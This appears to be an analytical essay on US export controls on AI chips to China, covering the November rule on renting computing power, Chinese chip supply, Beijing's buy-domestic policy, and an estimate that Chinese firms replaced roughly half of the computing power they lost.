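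Chinese developers seem to prefer rented Nvidia chips to Chinese-made ones. In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese developers were looking for ways to rent Nvidia's next generation of chips and increasingly accepted that Chinese hardware was unlikely to catch up soon.

### Why companies thought renting was legal

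BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and its 2023 licence requirement for chips exported "for" a Chinese-owned company did not expressly mention renting, as National Law Review notes. In 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's restrictions on AI models, which would have limited rental services. A company could reasonably conclude from this that it was free to rent computing power.

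BIS now disputes this. WilmerHale describes the earlier position as "less settled" than the ban on direct sales, which is probably fairer than calling it legal or illegal.

Some researchers wanted renting to remain legal. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* gave the same reason as Egan and Heim, that a provider can cut off a customer at any time. It also predicted that a blanket ban would send Chinese customers to less regulated providers and encourage China to develop its own computing. The November rule is the first real test of that prediction, although BIS requires a licence above a threshold rather than banning all renting.

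### How many chips Chinese makers can supply

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese makers have sold chips with a combined computing power of about 904,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of this. It has supplied about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the newer 910Cs since the start of 2024, which together equal about 701,000 H100s. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, follows with 70,500 H100-equivalents, and Cambricon with 44,000. Several other makers have sold fewer than 20,000 each.

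ChinaTalk doesn't divide these sales by year, and the figures for some smaller makers stop in mid-2025. There appears to be no published count of the finished chips China has made in 2026. Fedasiuk and Torres expected its factories to make millions of high-end pieces of silicon this year. Each 910C contains two, so 2 million would be enough for a million 910Cs, or about 770,000 H100-equivalents. That would nearly double the total Chinese makers had sold before.

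Finished chips also need fast memory, which comes mostly from companies outside China, and the United States has restricted exports of the advanced kinds to China since December 2024. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, may relieve the shortage over the next two years. Until then, an estimate based only on the silicon probably overstates how many finished chips buyers can get.

The other limit is manufacturing. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report from December 2026, cites sources who think Chinese production can't keep up with demand. SMIC, the country's leading foundry, has struggled to expand. Some Chinese designers had their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan instead, but the November rule closed one way for some of them to do this without an individual licence. TSMC has since suspended some advanced orders and steered these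 designers towards much older manufacturing processes.

The November rule therefore pushes Chinese buyers towards Chinese chips while making some of those chips harder to produce. Critics who expect restrictions to benefit Nvidia's rivals usually assume that those rivals can expand. Huawei, which already has its AI chips made in China, may gain at the expense of smaller Chinese designers that depended on TSMC.

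It is also unclear how fast Chinese chips run in practice. ChinaTalk compares them by rated speeds, and nobody has published enough independent tests of large Huawei clusters to show whether the chips reach those speeds.

### How much of the switch is Beijing's doing

Nvidia earned roughly $17 billion in China in its 2025 financial year, about 13% of its revenue, according to Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips*. Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the company claimed to have "zero share" of China's data centre computing market.

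That figure covers Nvidia's lawful sales at the time, but the company's older and smuggled chips were still running. ChinaTalk counts about 441,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally, and 452,000 of smuggled chips. If the smuggled chips are all Nvidia's, the company supplied about half of the computing power installed in China. No reliable figure appears to exist for its share of sales in 2026.

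Both governments contributed to the fall in Nvidia's sales. The United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu then began testing alternatives such as Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tech companies scramble to ditch Nvidia as Washington tightens export controls*. Industry executives expected switching chips to be expensive and to disrupt development for about three months. The timing suggests American policy caused at least this part of the search for substitutes.

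The Chinese government was also pressing buyers to use Chinese chips. In March 2024, Shanghai announced that more than half of the computing and storage chips in its data centres should be Chinese by 2025. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc yêu cầu trung tâm dữ liệu của Nhà nước* reports that China planned a similar requirement for state-owned data centres nationwide. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese officials told companies to avoid the chip.

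In September that year, China's internet regulator went further and told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules. Several companies had planned to order tens of thousands, according to NDTV Profit's *China Orders Firms To Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says*. Two months later, Beijing required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

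No American ban directly caused the cancellation of the RTX orders. Someone who looked only at Nvidia's revenue would wrongly count those lost sales as displacement caused by export controls.

But Beijing's policy may be partly a response to those controls. Chinese officials have good reason to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, and the Shanghai target came after two rounds of American restrictions. If the controls led Beijing to require Chinese chips, they also indirectly caused the resulting purchases. However, China has supported its chip industry since 2014, so some of the pressure to buy Chinese chips would have existed anyway.

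H200 sales to China have been permitted since January 2026, which might have helped to separate the two causes. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) said that allowing these sales didn't appear to be changing China's push for its own chips. This supports the view that Beijing would continue regardless. But it was an early judgement, and few companies could choose freely between H200s and Chinese chips. King reports a limit of 75,000 H200s per customer, and ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its count because regulators had not yet cleared the orders.

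### The first weeks of the November rule

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (over $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. According to sources cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Tencent is now considering giving Chinese suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. None of the three has decided how much to move, because they don't yet know how strictly the United States will enforce the rule.

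If Chinese makers are already selling every chip they can produce, Tencent's 15 billion yuan would at first mostly raise prices or take chips from smaller buyers. The companies also don't seem to be moving all the money. Reuters' sources expect Tencent's total spending to fall in 2027 and growth in AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, while Alibaba has said it may lower its long-term target for data centre capacity. This suggests displacement will be below 100%, at least at first.

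Smaller developers have fewer options. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, prefers to train on rented foreign chips. If it loses access to all of them, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to a source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The source doesn't think capacity available inside China could make up the difference. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

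Moonshot's search for chips in Europe is a sign of displacement, but the rule also covers European data centres. If it stays within the rule's threshold or a provider gets a licence, Moonshot will have changed countries, but its supply will still be monitored. It may also fail to find any chips.

The delay at another developer, Z.ai, is weaker evidence. Z.ai had planned to release its next large model in November but didn't, and the launch could slip into 2027. One source partly blames American companies' defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable one. Since the model was already late, the rule can explain at most part of the delay.

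Nvidia reacted almost immediately by telling server makers to stop shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company, may lose a planned deal to provide computing power to ByteDance, and some banks have stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project, according to CNA. An executive at another cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for the new licence.

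*Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* (Singh) reports that some sellers have told neoclouds to drop all Chinese customers if they want more Nvidia chips. This is stricter than BIS's rule, which still allows a data centre to rent Chinese companies up to about 750 H100s' worth of computing power without a licence. A seller may find it simpler to avoid those customers than to check the total, but this also takes computing power away from companies that BIS chose not to restrict.

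Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules* relays a CNBC report that sellers were offering new buyers thousands of B300s that had been meant for Chinese customers. Jack Duhamel, who runs the marketplace GPU Mart, and two other people connected the increase in offers to the tightened remote-access rule. These offers are evidence that some demand has disappeared from the controlled channel, but not much so far. Even 9,000 B300s have only about 2% of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent.

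Asian data centres have also tried to rent spare capacity to American customers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The hourly price to rent a B300 fell by 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Prices would be expected to fall if Chinese customers left and nobody immediately replaced them, but they had already started to fall in October, before BIS announced the rule. The data and the explanation both come from Liquid Compute, which is building an exchange for computing power and benefits from interest in this market.

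This evidence is early, and much of it comes from anonymous sources. The rule gives existing data centres until 17 February 2027 to get licences, so customers may be testing alternatives they will never use. Shipments already on their way could proceed under the old rules for up to 30 days, so trade figures for the first month will show less of the effect than later figures.

GovAI's prediction looks partly right. Chinese companies are turning to Chinese chips, as it expected, but there is little sign yet that they have found less regulated providers with enough Nvidia chips to replace what they might lose. To replace a million rented H100-equivalents, Chinese chipmakers would have to raise their planned output by more than all the sales ChinaTalk had counted for them.

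### China's total computing power

ChinaTalk adds four sources together to estimate the computing power available to Chinese companies.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
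| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The second part of the study rounds this total to 2.7 million. Both figures are about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the largest chip designers had shipped worldwide.

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but by adding up the work that China's AI systems do. It estimates that serving users and running other AI applications keeps about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy at any moment. Because the chips used for this work can't all be busy at once, ChinaTalk divides by 55% to get 431,000, then adds 128,000 for training. It then divides the total of about 558,000 by 20%, its guess at the share of China's chips in use at a given time.

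This agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Changing the last guess from 20% to 10% or 30% would change the answer to 5.6 million or 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice, in both the 55% and the 20%. Training work averages about 34,000 H100-equivalents over the year, so only about 271,000 are busy at once. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half of ChinaTalk's answer.

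A reader's comment on the first article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second. The total is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. It would be about 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit operations.

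### A displacement rate for AI chips

Chinese companies lost computing power to American controls, and these figures allow a rough estimate of how much of it they replaced. The estimate covers chips acquired up to about the end of 2025 and computing power rented before the November rule.

The fall in legal sales to China is the number of foreign chips it would have bought without export controls, minus the number it bought legally. Nobody knows the first number, but Nvidia earned 13% of its revenue in China when its best chips were already barred there, and 13% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents is 2.6 million. Without controls, the share would probably have been higher. A fifth, or 4 million, is a reasonable guess, and would have given China slightly less computing power than Google owns. Chinese companies legally bought 460,000, so the estimated fall is 3.54 million.

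The calculation should count only the growth in other channels that the controls caused. It includes all smuggling, which exists because of the controls. It includes three quarters of rented computing, because ByteDance runs TikTok for users around the world and would have rented some computing abroad anyway. It includes half of the sales of Chinese-made chips, because Beijing's own policy would have created some of them.

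| Source | H100-equivalents | Share caused by controls (guess) | Counted as displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled | 660,000 | All | 660,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | Three quarters | 770,000 |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | Half | 452,000 |
| Total | 2,590,000 | | 1,882,000 |

displacement rate = 1.88 million ÷ 3.54 million ≈ 53%

On these assumptions, Chinese companies replaced slightly more than half of the computing power they lost, leaving them with about 1.7 million fewer H100-equivalents than they would otherwise have had.

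The smuggling figure is Epoch AI's median. It replaces ChinaTalk's 452,000, since adding the two would count the same chips twice. Some of Megaspeed's chips could also be counted twice. Epoch AI's estimate treats some of the chips that Nvidia couldn't find at Megaspeed's sites as smuggled, but Chinese customers might be renting them elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Removing all 111,000 H100-equivalents would lower the rate by only three percentage points.

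The guesses matter much more. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Range tried | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| What China would have bought freely | 5 million to 2.6 million | 41% to 88% |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 43% to 80% |
| Share of Chinese-made chips caused by controls | None to all | 40% to 66% |
| Amount rented abroad | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 44% to 70% |
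| Share of renting caused by controls | Half to all | 46% to 60% |

The estimated displacement rate depends most on how much China would have bought without restrictions, and better records could never supply that number. A plausible range for the rate is therefore about 40% to 90%, though it could be outside that range if several of the guesses are wrong in the same direction.

The displacement rate also depends on how chips are counted. ChinaTalk counts an H20 as 15% of an H100, although its large, fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at running trained models. If each of the 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally counted as a whole H100, legal purchases would rise to 1.7 million, the fall in the controlled channel would shrink to 2.3 million, and the displacement rate would be 83%. In that case, the controls limited China's capacity to run models much less than its capacity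 to train them.

Chinese-made chips account for only about a quarter of the estimated displacement. They replaced 13% of the lost purchases, or 26% if the controls caused all of the Chinese makers' sales. Renting accounts for two fifths, and the November rule is meant to stop it. If the rule had been in force from the start and had stopped all the renting that earlier controls caused, the displacement rate would have been about 31%, assuming smugglers and Chinese makers hadn't supplied more to compensate.
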